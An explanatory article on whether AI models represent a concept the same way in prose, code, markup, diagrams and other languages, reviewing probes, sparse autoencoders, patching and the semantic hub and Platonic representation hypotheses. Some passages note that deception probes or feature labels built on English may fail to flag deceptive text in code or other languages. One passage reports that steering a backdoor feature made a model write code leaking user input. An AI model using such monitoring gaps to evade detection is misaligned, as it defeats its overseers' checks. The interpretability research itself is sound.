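# Do AI models represent a concept the same way in code, markup, diagrams and prose?

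## What it means for a concept to stay the same across formats

A representation inside an AI model is format-invariant if it stays the same when only the surface format of the input changes. The surface format is how the content is written or drawn, for example in a particular language or script, in code, in markup, in mathematical notation or as an image.

The same dot can appear in prose, code, markup or a diagram. In English, it is "a small black dot, 35 units from the left edge of the drawing and 40 from the top". A line of Python could draw it with `draw_circle(x=35, y=40, r=5, color="black")`. In SVG, a markup language for drawings, it is `<circle cx="35" cy="40" r="5" fill="black"/>`. A diagram shows the dot itself. If the dot is placed inside a yellow circle with a second dot beside it, it becomes an eye in every version, even though the text versions have few characters in common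 and the diagram has none.

The SVG line comes from a smiley face in *Circuits Updates* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers there found an internal unit that responds to eyes in SVG code, in faces typed with keyboard characters and in prose in several languages. It responds to the SVG dot only after an earlier circle has set the outline of a face. Something in the model therefore seems to be common to several formats. How far this counts as the same concept depends on what "the same" means and on how a model represents concepts.

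### Activations, and how researchers read and change them

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or bits of punctuation, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list, using attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and blocks of simple units called neurons. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. In the three vision-language models (models that accept images and text) studied in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), a separate image encoder converts patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and the layers process these alongside the text tokens.

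An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed arrow in that space. Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that an activation reaches further along the arrow when the concept is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this assumption is testable only when someone specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. It has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. The definition of the concept also matters a great deal. The survey recounts an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model of the board game Othello, in which simple classifiers had only 62–75% accuracy at telling black discs from white but 99% at telling "my disc" from "your disc".

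Such a classifier is called a probe. The simplest kind averages the activations of examples that have a property and subtracts the average for examples that lack it. The difference is the probe's direction. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built one from ten labelled pairs of rule-abiding and rule-breaking texts. The probe scores a new text by multiplying the text's activation by the direction, number by number, and adding up the products. A monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Researchers often evaluate how well a probe ranks texts without setting a threshold. They use AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

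A probe finds only what its builder went looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that entry fires, which is zero for nearly all entries on any given token. Each entry is called a feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises firing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Because there are too many features for people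 to read through, another language model usually writes a short label for each, based on the texts on which the feature fires most.

None of this shows that the model uses the information researchers find in it. Researchers test that by intervening while the model runs, for example by steering, which adds or subtracts a direction. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model's replies began to describe the model as the bridge.

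Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) give the example of a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ends with "clean". A corrupted version pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". If copying one attention head's output from the original run into the corrupted one makes "dirty" a likelier answer, that head carries information about opposites that affects the output. A circuit is the set of components that together carry out a task.

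### Five senses of "the same"

A fair test needs matched pairs, meaning two inputs with the same content in different formats. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first generated logic-circuit problems, then wrote each one in 15 equivalent ways to keep the logic the same in every version. With such pairs, a claim that the representation is the same can mean any of five things.

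1. Decodability: in each format, some classifier can detect the concept. It may be a different classifier each time.
2. Shared direction: one direction or feature picks out the concept in every format.
3. Shared threshold: one cut-off on that direction's score separates presence from absence in every format.
4. Interchange: an activation from one format can replace its counterpart in another, and the model behaves accordingly.
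5. Shared circuit: the same components do the work.

The first three are nested. A shared threshold requires a shared direction, and a shared direction guarantees decodability. The reverse implications don't hold. None of the three implies interchange or a shared circuit, so the five don't form a single sequence from weakest to strongest.

Sadhu and colleagues give an example of a direction that travels without its threshold, although they changed the subject matter of the texts and not the format. On collections that played no part in building the direction, AUROC averaged 0.728, against 0.849 with a direction built for the collection in question. The threshold had to be set afresh each time, because a fixed one let false alarms soar. (A classifier that merely counted words also averaged 0.728, so the direction may owe part of its reach to vocabulary.)

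The attention heads that most affect a model's answer can differ from those that represent a concept the same way across formats. Opiełka and colleagues used patching to find the first kind. To find the second, they looked for heads whose outputs group prompts by concept, whether the prompts are open-ended or multiple-choice, in English or another language. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the top 20 heads of each kind did not overlap. Vectors built from the causally important heads were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors built from the format-stable heads could also steer the model, and did so more consistently across formats, but with smaller gains. Whether a researcher found a shared direction would therefore have depended on which method they used.

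Interchange can also hold for one pair of formats and fail for another. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts in six forms, including English prose, Python and mathematical notation. Classifiers trained on one form and tested on another identified the right concept 33–60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% by chance, which partly supports shared directions. Patching activations from English into the mathematical version left 65–73% of the model's ten most likely next tokens unchanged, compared with 16–22% for English into Python.

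Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits, or sets of components, that vision-language models use on a picture and on an equivalent text, for instance when counting objects in an image or words in a list. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the circuits caused little loss in performance, but swapping those that process the picture or the list caused a larger loss. Circuits with few components in common can therefore still do similar processing.

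### Offset, attenuation and rotation

A small geometric model helps to show why the senses come apart. Suppose that an activation $h$ in format $f$ is a sum:

$$h = m_f + y\,u + \varepsilon$$

The format part $m_f$ is common to everything in that format. The concept part $u$ is an arrow that enters when the concept is present ($y = 1$) and drops out when it is absent ($y = 0$). The noise $\varepsilon$ covers the rest. A probe with direction $w$ then gives the score

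$$w\cdot h = w\cdot m_f + y\,(w\cdot u) + w\cdot\varepsilon .$$

*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) had already proposed the same split for sentences in the multilingual model mBERT, with a language-specific and a language-neutral component. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, fitted a version of it to NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For words on their own, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance and a fixed shift per language for 25.7%. The remaining 30% or so includes noise and the effect of any concept that behaves differently in one language than in the others.

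Format can easily account for more of a model's representation than the concept does. In the five models Yuan and Su studied, the pattern of similarities between activations correlated with surface form at 0.43–0.53 and with the concept at only 0.10–0.20.

A format can disturb a probe's reading in three ways, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. A probe built on English prose scores 0 on average when the concept is absent and 2 when it is present. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and the alarm threshold is 1.

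| Second format | Average score, absent / present | AUROC of the English probe | Positives above the threshold | AUROC of a new probe built in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0 / 2 | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Offset of −1 | −1 / 1 | 0.998 | 50% | 0.998 |
| Attenuation by half | 0 / 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0 / 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.998 |

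An offset is a change in $m_f$ alone. It moves every score in the format by the same amount, which preserves the ranking within the format, so the concept stays decodable and the direction stays shared. The shared threshold fails, because half the positives in the table now fall below it. An offset of +1 would instead cause false alarms on half the harmless cases. Interchange may also fail, because an activation copied whole from a prose run into a code run includes the prose format part as well as the concept.

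The usual remedy is to subtract each format's average activation. When Mathewson subtracted each language's average, the ratio of distances between concepts to distances within a concept rose from 1.15 to 2.46. This method assumes that the concept is equally common in each format's sample. If it is more common in the code sample than in the prose sample, the code average contains more of the concept, and subtracting that average creates a new offset.

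Images and text offer the clearest example of an offset. The model CLIP places pictures and captions in one space, and *Hide and Seek* (2026) treats CLIP's embedding (list of numbers) for a caption about a dog as the average caption plus a dog part. When that dog part is scored against pictures, the average picture adds the same constant to every score. This doesn't affect how pictures rank as matches for "dog", but it can matter when choosing between "dog" and "cat", because each concept has its own constant. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that a single direction held 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. Subtracting the images' fixed offset along that direction changed 27% of the models' classifications and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting the complete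 averages of both images and texts instead raised accuracy by about 2.5 points.

Attenuation shrinks $u$ without changing its direction. The concept becomes harder to distinguish from noise, so decodability and the shared direction weaken without vanishing, and the shared threshold fails. Patching an attenuated activation into an English run should also change the output less than patching in the original would. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) reports a pattern of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. SAE features fired 20–26% more weakly on phrases in languages such as Hindi and Malayalam than in better-resourced ones, even though the activations as a whole stayed close to their English counterparts. The phrases were machine translations, so translation errors may explain part of the gap. Attenuation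 matters more for SAE features than for probes, because many SAEs set a feature to zero unless its input clears a built-in cut-off, so a feature can be zero even when the concept is still present in the activation.

Rotation changes the direction of $u$. At 60°, the English probe picks up half the concept, and its results are identical to those under attenuation. Only a new probe, trained on examples in the second format, can distinguish the two, because it recovers the whole concept after a rotation but nothing extra after an attenuation. At 90°, the old probe performs at chance, although the concept remains perfectly decodable. The nearly orthogonal vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found are close to this case. Rotation breaks the shared direction and the shared threshold, and it also breaks interchange unless later layers respond to both directions. The geometry doesn't determine whether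 the formats share a circuit, since two different sets of components can write the same direction into an activation.

We can expect a model's internal states to depend partly on format, since the model has to represent the format somewhere to continue a Python program in Python. But *Use and usability* (2026) argues that an internal state that means "there is a cat" is more useful to later processing if it is the same whether the cat is seen, felt or heard. That consistency also makes the state more useful to a monitor that reads it from outside the model.

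Most alignment research and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) uses English prose, as Yuan and Su point out, but models also read and write code, markup and, in many cases, images. A team that builds a deception probe on English text and runs it on a coding agent is assuming that the same threshold works for both. Its tests may have shown only that deception can be decoded from the model's activations on English text. Feature labels can hide the same gap. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, imagines a feature labelled "deception" that fires reliably on English, less on Russian and still less on Serbian in Cyrillic script. The label would be the same for all three, so an auditor who relied on it would have no warning that deceptive Serbian text could pass unflagged.

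## Theories of a shared space of meaning, and their tests

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, not directly for representing deception the same way in English and in Serbian, so any sharing between formats is a by-product. Theorists have reasons to expect such sharing, but only partial sharing.

One reason for a model to represent a concept the same way across formats is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of neurons and dimensions, and it would waste them if it learned addition separately for digits, English words and Chinese words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another because this saves capacity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) adds that fewer representations can serve all of a model's tasks as the number of tasks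 grows, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

Formats also have common statistics behind them, because people use them to describe the same world. Huh and colleagues work this out for an idealised world of separate events, in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Suppose that a network learns to tell whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

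$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c .$$

The fraction measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. If rain and umbrellas occur together in the world, they occur together equally often in the pictures and in the sentences, so the fraction is the same for both.

Real formats rarely match one to one, however. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The equation also fixes only the dot products between activations, which stay the same if all the activations are rotated together. A network could therefore use entirely different directions for pictures and sentences and still satisfy the equation in both.

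Two factors work against sharing representations across formats. If a format is rare in the training data, the model gets little signal for connecting it to anything else. And because a model has to continue Python in Python, at least its last layers must be specific to the format.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine these pressures in a theory that makes predictions layer by layer. They created pairs of artificial languages in which each sentence is generated as a tree. An abstract symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on down to the words. The two languages have the same rules for the upper levels of the tree but different rules and vocabularies for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation share the same upper levels, which each language completes with its own rules and words.

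For such data, the best possible way to predict the next word is known exactly. It works upward from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. A network that carries out one step per layer will therefore have language-specific content near its input and output, and common content in the middle. The middle layers won't match completely across languages, because they still carry lower-level details that the later layers need. Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on these languages and found this pattern.

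The researchers also varied how much of the training data came from each language. The rarer one language was, the less the model's representations of its sentences resembled those of their translations. According to the theory, this happens because a network learns the lowest-level rules first, and with few examples it never reaches the levels that the languages have in common. If the same holds for markup or notation, the formats that are rarest in a model's training data should share the least with the others.

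One of the theory's predictions also held in ordinary language models. If each layer adds something more abstract while carrying old details forward, then subtracting the part of a layer's representation that can be predicted from the previous layer should make the representations of a sentence and its translation more similar. This happened at most layers of two open models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on English sentences paired with Romanian or Polish ones.

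### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues took the name of their hypothesis from neuroscience, where some researchers believe that one region of the brain, the hub, integrates meaning from regions specialised for sight, sound and so on. Their claim is that a language model has a counterpart in its middle layers. They express it as an inequality:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w^{A}),\,M(w^{B})\big) \;>\; \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w^{A}),\,M(u^{B})\big)$$

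Here $w^A$ and $w^B$ are inputs with the same content in formats $A$ and $B$, and $u^B$ is an input in format $B$ with unrelated content. $M$ gives the model's activation for an input at some layer, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for activations at right angles. For example, the activation for an English sentence should be closer to the activation for its Chinese translation than to the one for an unrelated Chinese sentence.

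Wu and colleagues tested this on 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mix of languages. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of unmatched sentences from that of matched ones. Matched sentences were more similar, most clearly in the middle layers, as the theory of Doshi and colleagues would later predict.

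Arithmetic gave a similar result. An expression such as "5+3" was close to "five plus three", as expected, since models already give a digit and its name similar representations at the input. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value but shares no numbers with it, than to expressions with a different value. Exact translations were closer than other pairs by the widest margin in the early-middle layers, and the margin then shrank almost to zero.

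The inequality also held for 1,000 photographs and their captions in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, and for 1,000 sound clips and their labels in SALMONN, a model that accepts audio. Nobody had trained these models specifically to bring pictures or sounds close to their descriptions.

The list does not include code. Wu and colleagues considered the obvious test, pairing Python functions with their English specifications, but found the correspondence often too abstract and inexact to produce similar activations. They therefore used other methods, described below, to study code. The failure of the pairing test is a small piece of evidence against a common representation of whole programs and their descriptions.

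The test requires only that a matching pair be closer than a random pair, which is a weak standard. A Chinese sentence about steel prices can score higher than a random Chinese sentence about football merely because it is on the right topic, and a consistent similarity of 0.42 against 0.41 would count as a pass.

In the geometric model from the previous section, both sentences on the right of each comparison contain the same Chinese format part, which cancels out with dot products. The inequality can therefore hold on average however large the offset between English and Chinese is, and even if the concept part is weaker in Chinese or rotated by any angle less than 90°. A model could pass the test even if an English probe with a fixed threshold missed half or more of the Chinese positives. Of the five senses of "the same", the inequality offers some support for a shared direction but none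 for a shared threshold.

A harder comparison uses unmatched inputs that differ from the matched ones only in meaning. Wu and colleagues built one from English sentences and their logical forms, a notation that spells out who did what to whom. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they compared the correct logical form with one in which Eleanor and Evelyn were swapped. Both forms contain the same words, so they can't be told apart by topic or vocabulary. Across 2,233 such sentences, the correct form was closer to the English sentence, although BLOOM did little better than chance. This is better evidence of shared meaning than the 5,260 translations, but the sentences are far simpler.

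### Does the model work in English?

The second part of the hypothesis is that a model's dominant language anchors the common space. The evidence comes mainly from the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies its last layer's activation by a matrix that holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer's activation, as if that layer were the last.

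In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used the lens on Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. For the first half of the layers, the lens gave no sensible answer. In the later middle layers it gave "flower", and it gave the Chinese word only near the end. The pattern held across translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks. Many researchers and journalists already assumed that such models think in English, and the results seemed to confirm this.

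Wendler and colleagues more cautiously proposed that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages and partly at right angles to the directions that represent output words. On this view, "flower" appears because the concept space is closer to English, not because the model translates the prompt into English first.

Wu and colleagues extended the finding to natural text. When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the lens favoured the English version of the next word from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan-2 processed English text, the lens favoured Chinese at one stage. In BLOOM no language dominated, and the lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning. Yet BLOOM had passed the translation test, so a model can represent translations similarly without using English as an internal language.

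The lens also supplied most of the evidence on code. At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers scored the English word "and" above the actual next token. In function calls, the early and middle layers were closer to the name of an argument, such as "start" or "end", than to the expression the program contained. For images of a single colour, the lens's top word from LLaVA's whole vocabulary was the colour's name for somewhat more than 20% of image patches at the best layers, which is far above chance.

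Later work suggests that the internal-English claim is less general than it first appeared. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which also used the logit lens, found that the amount of routing through English varies by model. It was lowest in Aya-23-35B, a strongly multilingual model, and highest in Gemma-2-27b.

A deeper objection concerns the method of measurement. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) used three methods to identify the language of the same activations. The first two were the ordinary logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a correction at each layer to predict the final activation. The third ignored output words and compared each activation with those typical of each language to find the closest match.

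The three methods gave different results. The ordinary lens showed much more English, while the tuned lens and the resemblance method pointed more to the language of the task. When Bayazit and colleagues followed two model families through training, decoded words and resemblance seldom pointed to the same language at any stage. The tuned lens can't resolve the disagreement, because it learns to predict the final answer and may therefore hide any other language the model uses before reaching it. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens for this reason. There is also no independent record of a model's internal language to check the three methods against.

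The readings may only appear to conflict. An activation from a Chinese prompt can be close to other Chinese activations, because of its format part, and still have a component along the output vector for an English word. The resemblance method detects the closeness, and the logit lens detects the component. If so, finding "flower" in a middle layer shows that part of the activation can be read as English, but it is little evidence about whether the whole activation matches the one an English prompt would produce. The same caution applies to "and" in Python lists. Bayazit and colleagues studied only models of 7–9 billion parameters. They left out code and mathematics, so nobody has yet shown how far the readings diverge there.

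### Changing the output with English words

Interventions can help resolve this dispute because they test how a direction affects the rest of the model. Wu and colleagues used English words to change how models processed other formats, in most cases by adding the difference between the vectors for two English words at a middle layer.

| Input format | Model | Change made with English words | Effect at the best setting |
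|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | Llama-3 | Added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | Moved the sentiment of continuations about as well as the same words in the text's own language |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Added the difference between two number words | In over 90% of 846 sums, the model wrote a number one lower and then "+1" to correct the total |
| Python | Llama-2 | Added "start" minus "end" after `range(` | In 67% of 159 calls, the model wrote `range(0, end)` instead of `range(end)` |
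| Images of two colours | Chameleon | Replaced the activations for one colour with a vector built from colour words | In over 80% of 48 cases, the model named the new colour and the untouched one |
| Animal sounds | SALMONN | Added another animal's name minus the original's | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted towards the other animal |

The arithmetic and Python results are the most persuasive because the model did more than repeat the word it was pushed towards. In "4=1+3", pushing it towards "two" produced "4=1+2+1", which is still correct. In Python, pushing it towards "start" led it to write a zero in the right place, which requires the direction to represent the argument's role and not just the English word. Directions taken from English can therefore produce appropriate changes in other formats.

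These successes don't show that a concept's representations are fully interchangeable between formats. Adding a direction to an activation leaves the rest of it unchanged, including the part that encodes the format. Only the colour experiment replaced activations, and it used just four colours, the only ones Chameleon could reliably recognise. The concepts tested were also simple ones with single-word English names. This evidence doesn't show whether a direction for something like deception would carry over from prose to a program.

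### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A more ambitious hypothesis is that all sufficiently capable models are converging on one representation. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and models trained on either are supposed to recover the same statistical picture of the world behind them. The hypothesis concerns different models, such as one trained only on images and another only on text, so it bears only indirectly on whether one model represents a concept the same way in several formats.

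Researchers compare models by checking which items are nearest to each other in each one. They can't compare directions between models, because each model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. Suppose we have five captioned photographs, showing a husky, a wolf, a cat, a sledge and a lorry. In the vision model, the two photographs nearest to the husky are the wolf and the cat. In the language model, the two captions nearest to "a husky" are those for the wolf and the sledge. The two lists share one of two items, so the husky scores 0.5. The average over all the items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score for $k = 2$, where $k$ is the length of each list. A score of 1 means the two lists are identical for every item.

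Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and $k = 10$, Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16. Random lists would score about 0.01, so the models clearly had something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or real disagreement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the small collection made the models seem to agree more than they do. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make. Both choices are sensible, but the two models' lists of nearest neighbours no longer match.

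For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, agreement at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The larger collection's different source doesn't explain the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35–0.62 as the collections grew. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number. The models therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

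Missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain all of the gap. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100–250 words, well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. The tendency for agreement to rise with capability also looks weaker. When Koepke and colleagues added recent language models and measured their ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 stopped rising.

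Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined another source of error, the way similarity is measured. Some measures compare the overall shape of two activation spaces, and these give positive scores even to unrelated data when the spaces have many dimensions and the sample is small. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score highly by chance. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers, so measured similarity can rise with size even when the representations are no more alike.

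Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. It counts only similarity above what the shuffled data usually yields. After this correction, most of the upward trend in the global measures disappeared. For linear CKA, a common measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, not on a global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

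"Local" here describes a fairly coarse scale, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement at this scale, and the agreement that survived calibration may be the same agreement about broad categories.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison of local with global measures mixed up how much of the space a measure covers with whether it uses exact distances. Nearest-neighbour scores depend only on which items are close, whereas the global measures also depend on how close they are. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the researchers found the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this score also rose with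 capability, and across 204 pairs of vision and language models it correlated with the nearest-neighbour score at 0.968.

They then required distances to agree as well, giving each common link less credit the more its length differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference removes about 60% of the credit, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the rule can only reduce credit. It is more telling that the rise in scores with model capability also flattened as the rule became stricter.

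This reply changes the account of Gröger and colleagues. Representations converge on which items are near each other, at both scales, but much less on the exact distances. The reply doesn't answer Koepke and colleagues, because You and colleagues used the same 1,024 image–text pairs, which are too few to test fine distinctions.

Other critics question where the convergence leads, or what it would mean. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that other kinds of model converge towards the structure of language, citing an asymmetry towards language across 58 models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish that two models represent the same thing, and calls for more attention to how models use their representations in tasks. For example, a railway map and a wiring diagram could have the same pattern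 of connections but represent different things. Within a single model, researchers can examine use directly, as they did in the interventions with English words.

### From similar geometry to shared directions

Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not show that a monitor trained on one format works on another. Rotating all of a model's activations for code by 90° relative to those for prose would leave every list of neighbours within each format unchanged, but a probe trained on prose might then fail to detect the same concept in code.

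Doshi and colleagues showed that a single model can give two languages similar geometry without representing their common symbols along the same directions. They trained one transformer on two artificial languages that shared their upper rules. They then fitted a linear probe for the abstract symbols common to both, using activations from one language, and tested it on the other. When the training data contained no mixed sentences, the probe transferred poorly however much data the model had seen, even though the common rules had produced matching neighbourhoods in the two languages.

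The probe did transfer well once Doshi and colleagues replaced enough phrases in each language with their equivalents in the other. The amount of training data needed was inversely proportional to the rate of replacement, so halving the rate doubled the data needed. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the total number of times the two languages appear side by side in the training data.

If this carries over to other formats, a probe should transfer best between formats that often appear together in training data. For example, it should transfer well between English and Python, which often has English comments, and less well between English and SVG coordinates that appear without a description. Doshi and colleagues ran this experiment only on artificial languages, so the prediction is untested for code, markup and images.

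## Single features that fire on prose, markup and pictures

Similarity scores and lists of neighbours compare whole activations, so they can't show which part two formats have in common. To find that part, researchers can pick out one neuron or SAE feature and check which inputs make it fire. If the same feature fires on the word "eye" and on the code for a drawn eye, then at least for those examples the two formats share a direction, which is the second of the five senses of "the same way".

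### Neurons in CLIP and features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known early examples come from the part of CLIP that processes images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described single neurons there that respond to one theme in several visual forms. One fired on pictures of spiders, images of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. Neuroscientists had already found similar cells in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. However, CLIP's neuron received the written word as pixels, so it only linked different kinds of images.

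This breadth can be a weakness. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, describes another neuron in its summary *Multimodal neurons* that fires on both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". The researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering this neuron. They never found a neuron for San Francisco, though CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from the city, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated shape.

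SAEs are designed to find such directions. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but several of the features also fired on pictures. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired on images of the bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language the researchers tried, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese.

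For pictures, the researchers had to filter the results because one group of features fired strongly on many images regardless of content. They discarded every feature that also fired on an image of Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature then ranked first for the image of the bridge. The discarded features probably belong to the format part of the geometric model in the first section.

Another feature responded to errors in code. It fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It therefore seems to represent faults in programs rather than typing errors in general. It was the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues had found of an abstract code feature that spanned many programming languages. Simpler features, such as those for Python syntax, transferred to some extent to Java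 but not to Haskell, which differs more from Python.

Two security features fired on both text and images. A feature for vulnerable code fired on images of people bypassing security measures. A feature for discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) fired on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The backdoor feature could also influence code. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model wrote a backdoor that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it.

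However, these pictures and texts differ in content as well as format. One picture shows a necklace with a USB drive inside, for example, rather than a software backdoor. The feature may represent something broader, such as concealed access. If so, a monitor that relied on it to find backdoors in code could also flag spy cameras.

### A circuit for opposites in three languages

A feature can fire in several languages without affecting the model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. They replaced the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses 30 million sparse features to approximate what the neurons compute. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the features' effects on one another and on the answer, then removed the parts that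 mattered little.

Three of the prompts asked for the opposite of "small", one each in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features that promote the idea of "large". Separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word.

The researchers grouped 27 features in these graphs as multilingual. Of these, 20 fired on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. These counts leave out features that the researchers grouped as specific to one language, so they don't estimate how much the model shares between languages.

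Interventions gave stronger evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and inserted synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" in each language with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in that language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These results support the idea that features from one language can replace those from another, at least for the features tested.

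The synonym features made the new answer overtake the old one only at about four times their normal level. This threshold was similar in all three languages, so the experiment gives no sign that the model represents the operation much more weakly in Chinese than in English.

English still had a special role. The multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. This could help explain why English words appear in middle layers under the logit lens even when much of the processing is common to all languages.

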